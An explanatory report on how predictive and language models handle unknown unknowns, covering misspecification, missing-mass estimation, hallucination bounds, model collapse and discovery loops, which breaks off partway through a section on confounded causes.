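# Whether predictive models can represent unknown unknowns beyond their observed data

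## What counts as unknown to a predictive model

A predictive model is a system trained to assign probabilities or values to things it has not yet observed. A language model gives a probability for each possible next word, an image classifier gives one for each label on its list, and a weather model computes tomorrow's temperatures and winds from today's. All of them depend on records of past observations, which are always incomplete. Some events are so rare that none occurred while anyone was recording, and some causes were never measured. Statisticians, philosophers and machine-learning researchers have studied whether a model can still represent such things, but they do not always mean the same thing by "unknown".

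*Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) describes the standard way to train a predictive model. The designer fixes a hypothesis space, which is the set of prediction rules the model can express, and a loss function, which measures how far a prediction is from the actual outcome. The training procedure then searches for the hypothesis with the lowest average loss on the recorded examples. That average is only an estimate of the loss on future examples, so training may not find the best hypothesis in the space. Even that hypothesis may be worse than the best possible rule. For example, if the space contains only straight lines, training returns a straight line even when the true relationship is a curve.

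According to *Machine Learning* (2025), "model" can mean either the trained rule or the whole class of rules from which training chose it. The difference matters because a possibility that the trained rule rates as unlikely may still be in the class, but no rule in the class can rate a possibility that lies outside it.

A hidden cause, or latent variable, affects the observations but does not appear in them. A model can still account for a hidden cause if it includes a term for it. For example, an astronomer's model can include a term for the mass of a planet that no telescope has seen, and infer its value from the wobble of the star it orbits. A hidden cause is harder to account for when the model has no term for it.

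US Secretary of Defense Donald Rumsfeld made the distinction between "known unknowns" and "unknown unknowns", "the ones we don't know we don't know", famous on 12 February 2002, in a press conference broadcast as CNN's *Pentagon Briefing* (2002). The distinction can be made exact for a model. A known unknown is a question to which at least two hypotheses in the model's hypothesis space give different answers, when the data have not yet settled which is right. An unknown unknown is a possibility for which the space contains no specific hypothesis, so the model has no probability for it that evidence could raise.

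In *Beyond Uncertainty*, Steele and Stefánsson make the same distinction for human decision-makers, using the term "limited awareness". In their example, a conservationist considers releasing a moth to control an invasive cactus. She is unsure whether the moth will eat the cactus, but it has not occurred to her that it might eat native plants and become a pest itself. A colleague might point this out. Similarly, an unknown unknown to a model may be familiar to the people who use it.

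Physics has a closely related term, misspecification. In *Unknown Unknowns*, Cruz-Martinez, Cuesta-Lazaro and colleagues (2026) define a model as misspecified when no setting of its parameters reproduces the true process, including its hidden variables and causal structure. By this definition, a model can match every observed distribution and still be misspecified, a possibility that learning theory examines in detail. They also warn that the boundary between known and unknown unknowns is not fixed. For example, astronomers often estimate the distances of galaxies from their colours, and allow for the error by calibrating on a smaller sample with precise distances. If bright, nearby galaxies are over-represented in that sample, the allowance is itself wrong, which adds an unrecognised error to the recognised one.

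### A lamp and its switch

Suppose a model must use the position of one wall switch to predict whether a lamp is on. Each entry in its record gives the switch position, up or down, and the lamp's state, on or off. At least three different things can be missing from such a record, according to this report's own classification.

The record may cover only evenings when the switch was up. "Switch down" is then an **unseen case**, a value that the model can express but that never appears in its data. Several hypotheses in the space fit every recorded evening but predict different outcomes for this case. Perhaps the switch controls the lamp, or perhaps the lamp is always on. An unseen case is therefore a known unknown, and pressing the switch once may settle it. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) gives a mathematical version. An input can be 0 or 1, and all the training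 data come from input 0, where the outcome is a fair coin flip. At input 1, the outcome equals a hidden bit. No amount of data from input 0 gives any information about that bit, but one observation at input 1 reveals it.

Next, suppose the lamp turns blue. This is an **unlisted outcome**, a kind of outcome the model has no name for. The model's probabilities for "on" and "off" always add up to one, so blue gets no probability, and whoever keeps the record must either count the event as "on" or discard the reading. Hüllermeier and Waegeman give a similar case, in which a new rule for coin tosses adds the result "invalid" to heads and tails. How often unlisted outcomes arise depends on the output format. A language model can spell out almost any sentence from its word fragments, so very few sentences are literally unlisted, while a classifier with a fixed set of labels is much more exposed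 to unlisted outcomes.

The last possibility is a **missing variable**, a cause for which the model has no term. Suppose the lamp is wired like a staircase light, with a second switch in another room, and is on whenever the two switches match. Suppose also that the second switch is up on nine evenings in ten, whatever the position of the first. A model that receives only the first switch's position will learn that the lamp has a 90% chance of being on when that switch is up and a 10% chance when it is down. These frequencies are correct, and another thousand evenings of data would only confirm them. If the second switch's position is added to the record, the lamp becomes perfectly predictable. *Trust Me, I Know the Way* (2025) notes that omitted variables leave uncertainty even with infinite data, and that this uncertainty is usually classified as irreducible. *Uncertainty in Physics and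 AI* (2026) similarly notes that a richer model that tracks additional hidden quantities can resolve what a simpler one treats as noise.

The missing variable becomes a practical danger when its distribution changes. If a new tenant keeps the second switch down on nine evenings in ten, the model's 90% forecasts will be wrong nine times in ten, even though its inputs have not changed.

Fauriat (2026) argues in *The frame problem in quantitative practice* that whatever lies outside a model's specification does not appear at all, even as wider error bars. Fauriat discloses that a language model generated the article's prose, and the claim is an argument to be checked, not a finding. The claim is half right for the lamp. If the second switch never moved during the recording, its influence left no trace in the data. If it did move, its influence is in the data as scatter, but the model has no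 term that connects the scatter to a cause.

The enormous hypothesis space of a modern neural network does not by itself supply information missing from the inputs. Hüllermeier and Waegeman say that for such flexible methods, the best hypothesis in the space can safely be taken to be about as good as the best possible rule, other assumptions granted, but by "best possible" they mean best given the inputs supplied. The most flexible function of one switch still returns 90%. A network that receives the history of the lamp has more information, because a second switch that tends to stay in the same position affects yesterday's light as well as today's. Experiments would have to show whether training on such a history produces anything like a term for the second switch.

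Philosophers have drawn a comparable distinction. In *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, de Canson (2024) considers someone who wonders whether a wrapped book is a novel or a collection of poems and has never heard of short stories. Learning that short stories exist adds an outcome, while considering whether the book is a paperback or a hardback adds a variable that cuts across the old possibilities. De Canson treats these differences as merely intuitive and argues that every case splits an existing possibility more finely. That may be right logically, but the difference is still considerable for a working model. Anyone who looks at a blue lamp can see that the list was too short, while the second switch may operate for years without producing an observation that the model rules out.

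### Two senses of "represent"

To ask whether a model can represent the unknown is to ask one of two questions, and the answers can differ.

In the weaker sense, a model represents something new if it reserves probability for that thing without specifying what it is. The designer of the lamp model could add a third label, "something else", and give it 1%. Philosophers call this a catch-all proposition; de Canson paraphrases it as "a possibility beyond those I am entertaining". Image classifiers sometimes have a catch-all label too. *Known Meets Unknown* (2025) defines its task with a set of known classes and one extra label for any picture that belongs to none of them.

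In the stronger sense, a model represents a possibility only if it contains a specific hypothesis about it, for example that the lamp turns blue when the bulb overheats. This hypothesis implies when the blue light should appear, what would prevent it, and therefore which observation would test it. The label "something else" has no such implications. It covers a blue lamp, a green lamp and a shattered lamp alike, so at most the system can respond with caution, by declining to predict or calling a person.

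Even in the weaker sense, it is hard to say where the 1% comes from. De Canson rejects the argument, made by several philosophers, that any number for the catch-all is baseless because, by assumption, we know nothing about what it covers. For repeated sampling, Good–Turing estimation offers a partial answer by estimating the chance of something new from how often things have appeared so far.

Assigning an event probability zero is different from being unaware of it. *Decision-theoretic approaches to non-knowledge in economics* (2014), following the economist Schipper, points out that nobody can assign probability zero to an event because of being unaware of it, since assigning the probability already involves thinking of the event. A lamp model that gives "blue" probability zero represents blue, in the strong sense, and excludes it. A model with only "on" and "off" has no term for blue, so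 it assigns blue no probability, not even zero. Ordinary Bayesian updating can't fix either model, because it multiplies each hypothesis's existing probability by how well that hypothesis predicted the data, which can't raise a zero or add a missing hypothesis. To allow for blue, the first model needs a different number and the second needs a new term.

A catch-all category for outcomes also doesn't help with the staircase wiring, because the lamp is always either on or off and "something else" never occurs. The model's allowance for noise is the nearest thing to a placeholder for the second switch, but it works only while that switch is used the same way as before.

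### Three quantities that experience could change

Whether further experience leaves a model with fewer unknowns or more depends on what one counts.

**Missing mass** is the total probability of everything that has not yet appeared in the data. If four rolls of a fair die give 2, 5, 2 and 6, the faces 1, 3 and 4 have not appeared. Each has a probability of one sixth, so the missing mass is one half. This value depends on both the die and the rolls recorded, so someone who does not know that the die is fair, or how many faces it has, can only estimate it. Missing mass also covers only the variables that were recorded. Once the record shows the staircase lamp both on and off at each position of the first switch, the missing mass is zero, even though the record omits the second switch.

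**Epistemic uncertainty** comes from lack of knowledge, while aleatoric uncertainty comes from chance in the world. You would give heads a probability of one half if you knew a coin was fair, but also if you knew nothing about the coin and considered every degree of bias equally plausible. Hüllermeier and Waegeman use this example to show that a single probability is not enough to distinguish the two cases.

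The usual way to separate uncertainty due to chance from epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of knowledge, is to compare hypotheses. The share due to chance is the uncertainty that would remain if a given hypothesis were true, averaged over all the hypotheses not yet ruled out. The rest of the total is epistemic and measures how far the hypotheses disagree. In symbols, H(Y) = E[H(Y | h)] + I(Y; h), where Y is the outcome, h the hypothesis, H the entropy (a measure of unpredictability) and I the mutual information between Y and h. The following examples apply this formula to three states of knowledge about a coin, where a fair toss has one bit of uncertainty.

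| What is known about the coin | Probability of heads | Due to chance | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is fair | 1/2 | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Every bias is equally plausible | 1/2 | 0.72 bits | 0.28 bits |
| It has two heads or two tails, equally plausible | 1/2 | 0 bits | 1 bit |

Not everyone accepts disagreement as the measure of epistemic uncertainty. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, use a case like the two-headed or two-tailed coin to show how far definitions diverge. The coin's epistemic uncertainty is the greatest possible when measured by disagreement, but close to the smallest when measured by the number of hypotheses that remain plausible, since only two are left. Other researchers measure how far an input lies from the training examples, which gives no fixed answer for the coin.

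Many textbooks define epistemic uncertainty as the part that more data can remove. Young proves that this definition and the disagreement measure cannot both hold in general. In the hidden-bit example, the measure counts all the uncertainty at input 1 as epistemic, but more data from input 0 never reduces it. The measure is the better choice for the present question, because defining epistemic uncertainty as reducible would assume in advance what more data does to it.

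Disagreement among hypotheses is a limited measure of uncertainty because only hypotheses inside the space being considered can disagree. *Position* (2026), a paper on scientific discovery, warns that a single figure for epistemic uncertainty may suggest that only more data are missing when the real obstacle is that the available measurements cannot identify the underlying structure. The distinction between ignorance and chance also depends on the choice of variables. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) notes that even a coin toss becomes more predictable than chance to someone who knows the coin's full physical state.

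**The number of questions** a system can represent is the least familiar of the three quantities, and corresponds roughly to what de Canson calls the "capacity of discernment", the fineness with which an agent can tell possibilities apart. A small model with one two-position switch and a two-state lamp has four combinations. Each set of combinations corresponds to a proposition, which gives 16 propositions, including one that is always true and one that is always false. Adding blue as a third lamp state gives six combinations and 64 propositions, while adding the second switch instead gives eight combinations and 256 propositions. A question counts even if the system cannot answer it. Two models may therefore give the same 90% forecast for the same lamp even though only one has a term for the second switch, whose position it cannot observe. Only that model can represent the question of where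 the switch stands tonight.

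## Statistical theory: estimating the chance of something never seen

A catch-all label such as "something else" needs a probability, which can be estimated from the observations when they come from repeated sampling. *Besting Good—Turing* (Han, Niles-Weed and colleagues, 2025) traces the method to I. J. Good, who published it in 1953 after working with Alan Turing on codebreaking at Bletchley Park. The obvious approach, dividing each item's count by the sample size, gives probability zero to anything that did not occur. This is a serious fault for pairs of English words, because even a large corpus lacks most of the possible pairs.

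Suppose that every draw yields one type (a species, a word, a kind of fact) and that a particular type has probability p on each draw. The chance that n independent draws all miss it is (1 − p)^n. If they do miss it, the type adds p to the missing mass, and otherwise it adds nothing, so its average contribution is p(1 − p)^n. Summing over all types gives the expected missing mass:

E[missing mass after n draws] = Σ p(1 − p)^n

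We cannot compute this sum directly without knowing how many types there are and the probability of each, but we can estimate it by counting the types that appear exactly once. A type with probability p appears exactly once in n draws with probability np(1 − p)^(n−1), because its one appearance can fall on any of the n draws and the other n − 1 draws must produce other types. Summing over types gives the expected number of types seen once, and dividing by n gives Σ p(1 − p)^(n−1), which is exactly the expected missing mass after n − 1 draws. The number of types seen once divided by the number of draws, called the Good–Turing estimate, therefore estimates the missing mass with a lag of one draw.

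If 1,000 draws include 60 types that appear only once, the chance that the next draw is a new type is about 60/1,000, or 6%. This is because, if one of the 1,000 draws is removed at random, there is a 6% chance that the remaining 999 include nothing of its type, in which case it would have been new had it come last. The estimate assumes only that the next draw comes from the same process as the earlier ones.

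*How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen* (Lee and Böhme, 2024) reviews how far off the estimate can be. The one-draw lag makes it slightly too high on average, by no more than about 0.2 percentage points in this example. Random error matters more, and shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n. Chance could easily have made the count 52 or 68 instead of 60. In very small samples the estimate is close to useless. The four die rolls in the previous section (2, 5, 2 and 6) include two faces seen once, so the estimate is 2/4, which happens to equal the true missing mass. Had the rolls been 2, 2, 5 and 5, the estimate would have been zero and the true value two thirds.

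Lee and Böhme showed that the expected missing mass depends almost entirely on how many types one expects to see once, twice, three times and so on. The remainder depends on the unknown probabilities but shrinks exponentially as the sample grows. They used this result to search for better formulas and found some whose mean squared error was about 80% of Good–Turing's.

### Forecasting new species

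A related question is how many new types a larger sample would reveal. In the early 1940s the naturalist Alexander Steven Corbet spent two years trapping butterflies in British Malaya. He asked the statistician Ronald Fisher how many new species he could expect from another two years of trapping. These are Corbet's counts for the species he caught up to 15 times.

| Times caught | Species | Times caught | Species | Times caught | Species |
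|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 118 | 6 | 22 | 11 | 12 |
| 2 | 74 | 7 | 20 | 12 | 14 |
| 3 | 44 | 8 | 19 | 13 | 6 |
| 4 | 24 | 9 | 20 | 14 | 12 |
| 5 | 29 | 10 | 15 | 15 | 6 |

Fisher's answer was 75, which is what these counts give when added and subtracted in turn: 118 − 74 + 44 − 24 and so on. The reason for the alternating signs is as follows. Suppose that a species turns up λ times on average in the first period, and that the second period is t times as long. The chance that it escapes the first period and appears in the second is e^(−λ)(1 − e^(−tλ)). Expanding the bracket as a power series turns this into t times the chance of catching the species exactly once in the first period, minus t² times the chance of catching it exactly twice, plus t³ times the chance of three, and so on. Replacing those chances, summed over species, with the observed counts gives the forecast that Good and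 George Toulmin published in 1956:

new species ≈ tΦ₁ − t²Φ₂ + t³Φ₃ − …

Here Φ₁ is the number of species caught once, Φ₂ the number caught twice, and so on. When t is 1, every count has the same weight. When t is larger, the weights grow exponentially, and the forecast soon depends on the least informative counts. For a second period twice as long as the first, the 15 counts above give a forecast of 8,388 new species. Leaving out the last count changes the forecast to −188,220. One more species caught 15 times would add 32,768.

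Later statisticians stabilized the series by giving less weight to its later terms. Alon Orlitsky, Ananda Theertha Suresh and Yihong Wu proved in 2016 that this smoothing works for samples up to roughly log n times the original size, n, and that no method can reliably forecast much further.

### A placeholder chosen in advance

Bayesian statisticians often reserve probability for unseen categories before they collect any data. The best-known scheme is the Chinese restaurant process, in which observations are customers entering a restaurant with unlimited tables, and each table is a category. After n customers are seated, the next one joins an occupied table with probability proportional to the number of people at it, or starts a new table with probability α/(α + n). The analyst chooses α, and a larger value makes new categories more likely.

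With α = 64, the chance of a new category after 1,000 observations is 64/1,064, again about 6%. The process also implies that about 180 types should have appeared by then, around 60 of them once, so it agrees with Good–Turing when the data match those counts. If 500 of the 1,000 draws were types seen once, Good–Turing would put the chance of something new at 50%, while the process with α = 64 would still put it at 6%. Analysts usually estimate α from the data, which helps, but the chance of a new category still has to fall roughly as 1/n. In a growing collection of text, the chance of a new word falls more slowly than that. A two-parameter version, the Pitman–Yor process, allows for this slower decline by making the chance depend on how many categories have already appeared.

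Good–Turing needs independent draws from a fixed source, but assumes nothing about how many types there are or how common each one is. The restaurant process needs only that the order of the observations carries no information, but it adds a specific prior belief about how common types are. This prior lets it give sensible answers for tiny samples, where Good–Turing may return zero. Han and colleagues take an intermediate approach and infer the prior from the data. They prove that their estimator of the individual probabilities improves at the best possible rate, ignoring logarithmic factors, and that the usual modified form of Good–Turing does not. Their estimator also did better in tests on English text and US census data. All of these methods assume that the observer can tell whether two observations belong to the same type.

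### Facts that appear only once

A language model gives some probability to sentences that were not in its training text. Kalai and Vempala (2024), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, used the Good–Turing estimate to work out how much of that probability must fall on false statements. They consider arbitrary facts, which no rule can predict, such as that a named person ate a tuna sandwich at a certain restaurant last Tuesday.

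The argument depends on calibration. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 30% of the days for which she gives a 30% chance of rain. Kalai and Vempala group all the claims that a language model produces with the same probability. They call the model calibrated if, within each group, this probability equals the claims' average frequency in the source of the training text.

Suppose that half of the lunch reports in the source describe lunches that don't appear in the training data. The model can't distinguish these true reports from the far more numerous false ones that could be made up about the same people and restaurants, so it puts both kinds in the same groups and gives every report in a group the same probability. Calibration requires the total probability of those groups to match how often their members occur in the source, which is at least half the time. Since nearly all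 the members are false, about half of the lunch reports the model generates will be false.

The formal result, for a model that generates text without a prompt, is

rate of false statements ≥ S − C − 3R/δ − √(6 ln(6/δ)/n)

where S is the number of facts that appear once divided by the number of training documents n, C is the model's miscalibration, R is the ratio of true facts to false claims of the same kind, and δ is the chance that the bound fails. With half the facts appearing once, perfect calibration, a million documents, a million falsehoods for each truth and a 1% chance of failure, the rate must be at least 49%.

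Several assumptions favor the model. The training documents contain no errors, each holds at most one fact, and the world does not change. Kalai and Vempala also make a more demanding assumption, which they call regularity, that every unseen claim is equally likely to be true given the training data. If many people eat the same lunch every day, a model can learn the habit and guess correctly, so the bound weakens. The bound does not apply to arithmetic or anything else that follows a rule. It also does not imply that a model must invent titles of scientific articles, because most real titles appear many times in citations, indexes and CVs. Language models have invented titles anyway, so missing mass can't be the only cause of false statements.

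Despite the paper's title, the theorem allows for a language model that doesn't hallucinate, provided it is not calibrated. Companies first train a model to predict text and then adjust it in a second stage, post-training, which can make it less calibrated and more truthful. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) extended the analysis to models that answer questions and can say "I don't know". Its result for the first stage is similar. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. But it also points out that a model makes no errors if it always says "I don't know" or only repeats true sentences from its training data, though neither kind of model predicts text well.

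Kalai and colleagues argue that false answers survive post-training mostly because of how models are graded. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A random guess at a birthday is right about once in 365 tries, so guessing scores slightly better on average than saying "I don't know". When they asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for the first author's birthday, and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. The theory does not establish how well current models abstain when they should, so that has to be tested by experiment.

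Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, asked whether calibration is really the cause. They define a model's innovation rate as the total probability it gives to statements outside its training data. A model that makes false statements must innovate, since the framework treats all the training data as true. Conversely, a model that innovates gives some probability to a falsehood, except with probability at most K/U, where K is the largest number of facts the source can contain and U is the number of statements absent from the training data. This follows because regularity makes every unseen statement equally likely to be true, and at most K of them are true.

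With probability at least 1 − δ, the rate of false statements is at least the innovation rate (the probability the model gives to new statements) multiplied by 1 − K/(δU), where K/U is the largest share of unseen statements that can be true. If only one unseen statement in a million can be true and δ is 1%, at least 99.99% of the probability given to new statements falls on false ones. This bound does not depend on calibration, so giving up calibration does not help a model that still makes new statements. More training data helps only if it lowers the innovation rate.

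This follows almost directly from the regularity assumption, which rules out learning any pattern that separates unseen truths from unseen falsehoods. Das and Srivastava cite Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan, who showed in a different framework that a learner given only valid sentences from an unknown language can eventually generate new valid ones. Das and Srivastava's own experiment is also limited. They trained simple models, which choose each word from the few words before it, on 2,350 customer reviews, and found that the rate of bad outputs closely followed the innovation rate. But the human and automated judges decided only whether a text could be a review, not whether it was true.

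A calibrated language model represents the unknown well in the weaker sense described in the previous section, because it gives unseen facts about the right amount of probability. But it can express this probability only as specific claims, almost all of them wrong. "I don't know" is a catch-all label that lets the model reserve the probability without filling in the details.

### Theorems a model has not yet listed

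The same statistics can be applied to a language model's output. In *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities*, Li, Xin and colleagues (2025) asked nine models to list mathematical theorems and estimated how many more each would name with more queries. They sent every model the same prompt 30,000 times, asking for 20 theorems each time. They then discarded any name they could not find on Wikipedia, MathSciNet or ProofWiki, merged different names for the same theorem, and counted how often each theorem appeared. They used a smoothed version of the Good–Toulmin series to estimate how many new theorems to expect from 100 times as many queries.

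| Model | Theorems listed | Estimated total | Share already listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-V3-70B | 1,432 | 1,706 | 84% |
| ChatGPT-3.5-turbo | 868 | 1,064 | 82% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 702 | 1,189 | 59% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 444 | 1,162 | 38% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 120 | 201 | 60% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100 | 515 | 19% |

Newer models have since replaced all of these, but the results still show that estimating unlisted knowledge can change how models rank. ChatGPT-3.5 listed more theorems than ChatGPT-4o but had a lower estimated total. Li and colleagues conclude from their experiments that models typically express only 20–50% of their estimated knowledge. That range is too low for the theorem test, in which seven of the nine models listed more than half of their estimated total.

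The totals deserve caution for two reasons. First, the forecast reaches 100 times beyond the data, while the natural logarithm of the 600,000 requested answers is only about 13. Orlitsky, Suresh and Wu's limit holds only up to a constant factor, so this doesn't prove the forecast wrong, but it puts the forecast well into the range where the smoothing largely determines the answer. Second, the totals depend on the prompt. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 120 theorems show that it kept giving the same famous examples when asked for a list, but it might well have correctly answered a question about a specific lesser-known theorem. The method estimates how many theorems this prompt would eventually bring out, including those the model already has but the examiner hasn't seen.

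### When the missing mass can rise

Further independent draws from a fixed source can never increase the missing mass. Drawing a type already seen leaves it unchanged, and drawing a new type reduces it by that type's probability. The Good–Turing estimate can still rise. If the 1,001st draw in the earlier example is a new type, 61 types have now been seen once, so the estimate rises from 6% to about 6.1% even though the true missing mass has fallen.

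This guarantee fails if the source changes. Suppose the 6% figure is correct, but after the climate changes, one butterfly in five belongs to a species new to the area. The other four-fifths still have a missing mass of 6%, so the total is now 0.8 × 6% + 20%, or nearly 25%. The estimate from the old record would still be 6%, because the record predates the change. New draws will bring the missing mass down again only if the source then stays the same for long enough.

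The missing mass can also rise because the record loses types, as happens when developers retrain a model on its own output. In the simplest case, the model is a table of frequencies, and each generation learns from 1,000 draws from the previous table. A type with a frequency of one in a thousand has a 37% chance of not being drawn in the first round. If it isn't drawn, its frequency in the next table is zero and it can never come back. The missing mass, measured against the original source, grows with every type that drops out. This is usually called *model collapse*. According to *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026), a loop with no real data ends with a single outcome, and performance on rare items deteriorates early.

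The obvious remedy for model collapse is to keep the original data. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026) summarises theory showing that if each generation's output replaces the previous training data, the variety of the learned distribution shrinks towards zero, whatever the model's capacity. If developers instead add the output to the real data they already have, the process stays stable in the long run. In *A theoretical basis for model collapse in recursive training*, Borkar (2025) proves that the training loop collapses without fresh data from outside. With fresh data at every step, he finds a different outcome, which he calls "degeneration".

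Even when a model is stable in the long run, rare items can lose some of their share in the meantime. Zhang, Du and Luhan (2026), in *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration*, studied image generators trained on a mixture of fresh real examples and the previous generator's output. They used Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing and accessories, with bags as the rare category. After six rounds, a classifier still labelled more than a fifth of the generated images as bags, but the most typical bags had fallen to 57% of their original share. Counting bags would not have revealed this loss, because random changes to the recycled images had pushed other items into the category while moving typical bags away from its centre.

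Zhang and colleagues gave each generation a fixed number of real examples and did not let the data accumulate, so their result does not contradict the stability theorems. It does show that supplying real data is not enough by itself. If developers keep every original example, no recorded type can vanish from the record, and the record's missing mass can't rise while the source stays fixed. These guarantees do not cover a model trained on the record. If each round adds as much synthetic data as there was real data at the start, the originals make up a tenth of the total after nine rounds, and rare types may depend on very few examples.

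### Discovery by generating and checking

Some retraining loops include a check on the output. In automated mathematics, for instance, a model proposes formal proofs, a program verifies them, and the model learns from the ones that pass. Avestimehr, Duffy and Médard (2026), in *NOVA*, ask when such a loop will find everything there is to find. They prove that it eventually will, with probability one, if the number of valid items is finite and four conditions hold:

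- The system never loses a valid item that it has accepted.
- The model keeps giving each undiscovered item enough probability that the expected number of batches containing it, added up over all future rounds, is infinite.
- The checker accepts each valid item with at least some fixed probability.
- The checker never accepts an invalid item.

The second condition is the hardest to guarantee. In Avestimehr and colleagues' model of retraining, items the system has already accepted receive a bonus each round, and the bonuses compound. If an accepted item gains 10% on an undiscovered one in each round, the undiscovered item's relative probability falls by a factor of about 14,000 in 100 rounds. It may then stay undiscovered forever, even though the model could originally have produced it. They show that pulling each new version back towards a fixed base model, for example by replaying the original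 data, keeps every item's probability within a constant factor of its starting value. This result strengthens the advice to keep the original data, though they prove it for a simplified mathematical model and do not test it on a neural network.

Pulling the model back to its base does not widen the range of what it can produce. If retraining never adds an item that the previous version gave zero probability, the retraining loop can't find anything that the first version could not produce. Modern language models give almost every sentence a probability above zero, so for these models Avestimehr and colleagues count an item as out of reach if the model is too unlikely to generate it within the computing budget. Getting past this limit takes a new mechanism, such as a person who suggests where to look.

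Even items that the model can produce take more and more samples to find. If the probability of the kth most likely item falls as k^(−α), with α greater than 1, the number of samples needed for D discoveries grows as D^α. With α = 2, ten times as many discoveries need a hundred times as many samples. Checking errors also make up a larger share of apparent discoveries as real ones become rarer. Suppose that half of all outputs are invalid, and that the checker accepts every valid output but also 1% of the invalid ones. When 5% of all outputs are new and valid, about 9% of the new acceptances are errors, and when only 0.5% are new and valid, the error share rises to half.

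The Good–Turing estimator has a limited role here. Applied to a batch of 1,000 outputs, it estimates the chance that the next output differs from everything in that batch. But that output could still be an invalid proof, or a theorem that the system proved months ago. The relevant probability is that the next output is valid and missing from the whole accumulated collection, and someone has to check outputs for both validity and novelty to estimate it.

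### How much, but not what

A Good–Turing estimate indicates how much is unseen but not what it is, because it uses only the counts. If Corbet had mixed up the names of all his butterflies, the forecast would still have been 75 new species, so it can't contain information about their wings or habitat. Similarly, an engineer might learn from a log of rare road hazards that one hazard in fifty will be of a new kind, without learning whether to prepare for a mattress or a horse. To predict what the new thing looks like, a model needs some structure that links the seen types to the unseen ones, and the regularity assumption in the language-model theorems excludes that kind of structure.

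The counts also depend on an earlier decision about what makes two observations different. When Li and colleagues accepted laws, lemmas, formulas and similar items as well as theorems, ChatGPT-4o's estimated total rose from 1,189 to 2,410. Calculations on the counts could not have shown which list was right, or revealed a variable that nobody recorded, such as the staircase lamp's second switch.

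## Learning theory: causes a model cannot express or data cannot distinguish

Learning theorists distinguish two reasons a model may fail to account for an unrecorded variable that affects the outcome, even as it receives more observations. The first is misspecification, where no hypothesis in the model's hypothesis space includes the hidden cause. A wider hypothesis space can fix this. The second is that the space contains the correct hypothesis but also a wrong one that predicts exactly the same observations. Telling those two apart requires a different kind of data.

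### Growing certain of the nearest hypothesis

Suppose a glued joint holds with probability 0.9 in dry air and 0.1 in damp air. Dry and damp air are equally common, but the workshop does not record the humidity. A model assumes that the joints hold at one fixed rate. It starts with every rate between 0 and 1 equally plausible and updates by Bayes' rule.

About half the joints hold, so the estimate settles near 0.5. Its standard deviation is about 0.5/√n after n joints, which is 0.05 after 100 and 0.005 after 10,000. But the real chance that any particular joint holds is 0.9 or 0.1, so the estimate is always wrong by about 0.4, which is 8 standard deviations after 100 joints and 80 after 10,000.

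This happens because Bayes' rule compares the hypotheses only with one another. If half the joints hold, the results favor a rate of 0.5 over a rate of 0.6 by about 8 to 1 after 100 joints and by more than 700 million to 1 after 1,000. The hypothesis that the rate depends on the air is not in the space, so it gains nothing. The statistician Robert Berk proved a general version in 1966. Under fairly mild conditions, a misspecified Bayesian learner concentrates its belief on the hypotheses nearest to the true process. "Nearest" here means having the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average extra loss from predicting with a hypothesis q when the true probabilities are p:

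D(p‖q) = Σ p log(p/q)

In the workshop, any fixed rate diverges by at least 0.53 bits per joint from the predictions of someone who knows the humidity, and more data never reduces that minimum. Once the model has settled on 0.5, the usual measure of epistemic uncertainty leaves out this gap. It counts the whole bit of uncertainty about the next joint as chance, although a humidity gauge would remove more than half of that uncertainty.

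*A view on model misspecification in uncertainty quantification* (Kato, Tax and Loog, 2022) reaches the same conclusion through thought experiments. An ensemble estimates uncertainty by training the same network several times and comparing the predictions. The paper points out that all the members come from one hypothesis space, so they can agree on the same mistake. In one example, a road splits in two, but the model assumes that the correct path follows a bell curve around a single average. It steers the car between the lanes, and its estimate of epistemic uncertainty does not reflect this error.

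A plot of the recorded paths would reveal the mistake at the fork, because it would show two clusters with almost nothing between them. Whether the workshop's results reveal the missing humidity depends on how the weather changes. Suppose the air has a 1% chance of switching between dry and damp from one joint to the next. Successive joints then have the same result about 81% of the time, where the fixed-rate model predicts 50%. Anyone who lists the results in order will see long runs of successes and failures, and can suspect a missing cause without knowing what it is. The model also overstates its precision. Because neighboring joints share the same air, the success rate varies by about 0.04 between sets of 10,000 joints, eight times the 0.005 that the model predicts.

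Now suppose that the air is equally likely to be dry or damp for each joint, independently of the others. Each joint then holds with probability ½ × 0.9 + ½ × 0.1 = 0.5, independently of earlier results. Every possible sequence of n results has probability 2^(−n), exactly as a fixed rate of 0.5 predicts, so there is no pattern for a test of these results to find. The model is still misspecified under the strict definition used in physics, which includes hidden variables. Gluing joints in pairs would reveal this, because two joints in the same air both hold or both fail 82% of the time.

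Kato and colleagues describe a trade-off in using a larger hypothesis space to reduce misspecification. A larger space is more likely to contain something close to the truth, but finding the best hypothesis in it from limited data is harder. If the new space doesn't include the old one, the change can even increase misspecification. They also note that neural networks can in theory approximate almost any function, but training may not find a good approximation, and the network may need an impractical number of units. They consider how to measure misspecification in practice an open question.

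### Two accounts of the same record

*Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) describes a stock trader who knows in advance which way a price will move. A slightly altered version of the example shows how two causes can be impossible to tell apart. Each evening the trader sees the next day's news, U, which is good or bad with equal probability. If it is good, she buys (A = 1) and the price rises (Y = 1). If it is bad, she does not buy (A = 0) and the price falls (Y = 0). Her log records A and Y but not U.

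The log fits the claim that her purchases push the price up. It fits equally well the claim that the news causes both.

| Account | Log shows "bought, rose" | Log shows "did not buy, fell" | Price rises after a forced purchase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buying raises the price | 1/2 | 1/2 | Always |
| The news causes both | 1/2 | 1/2 | Half the time |

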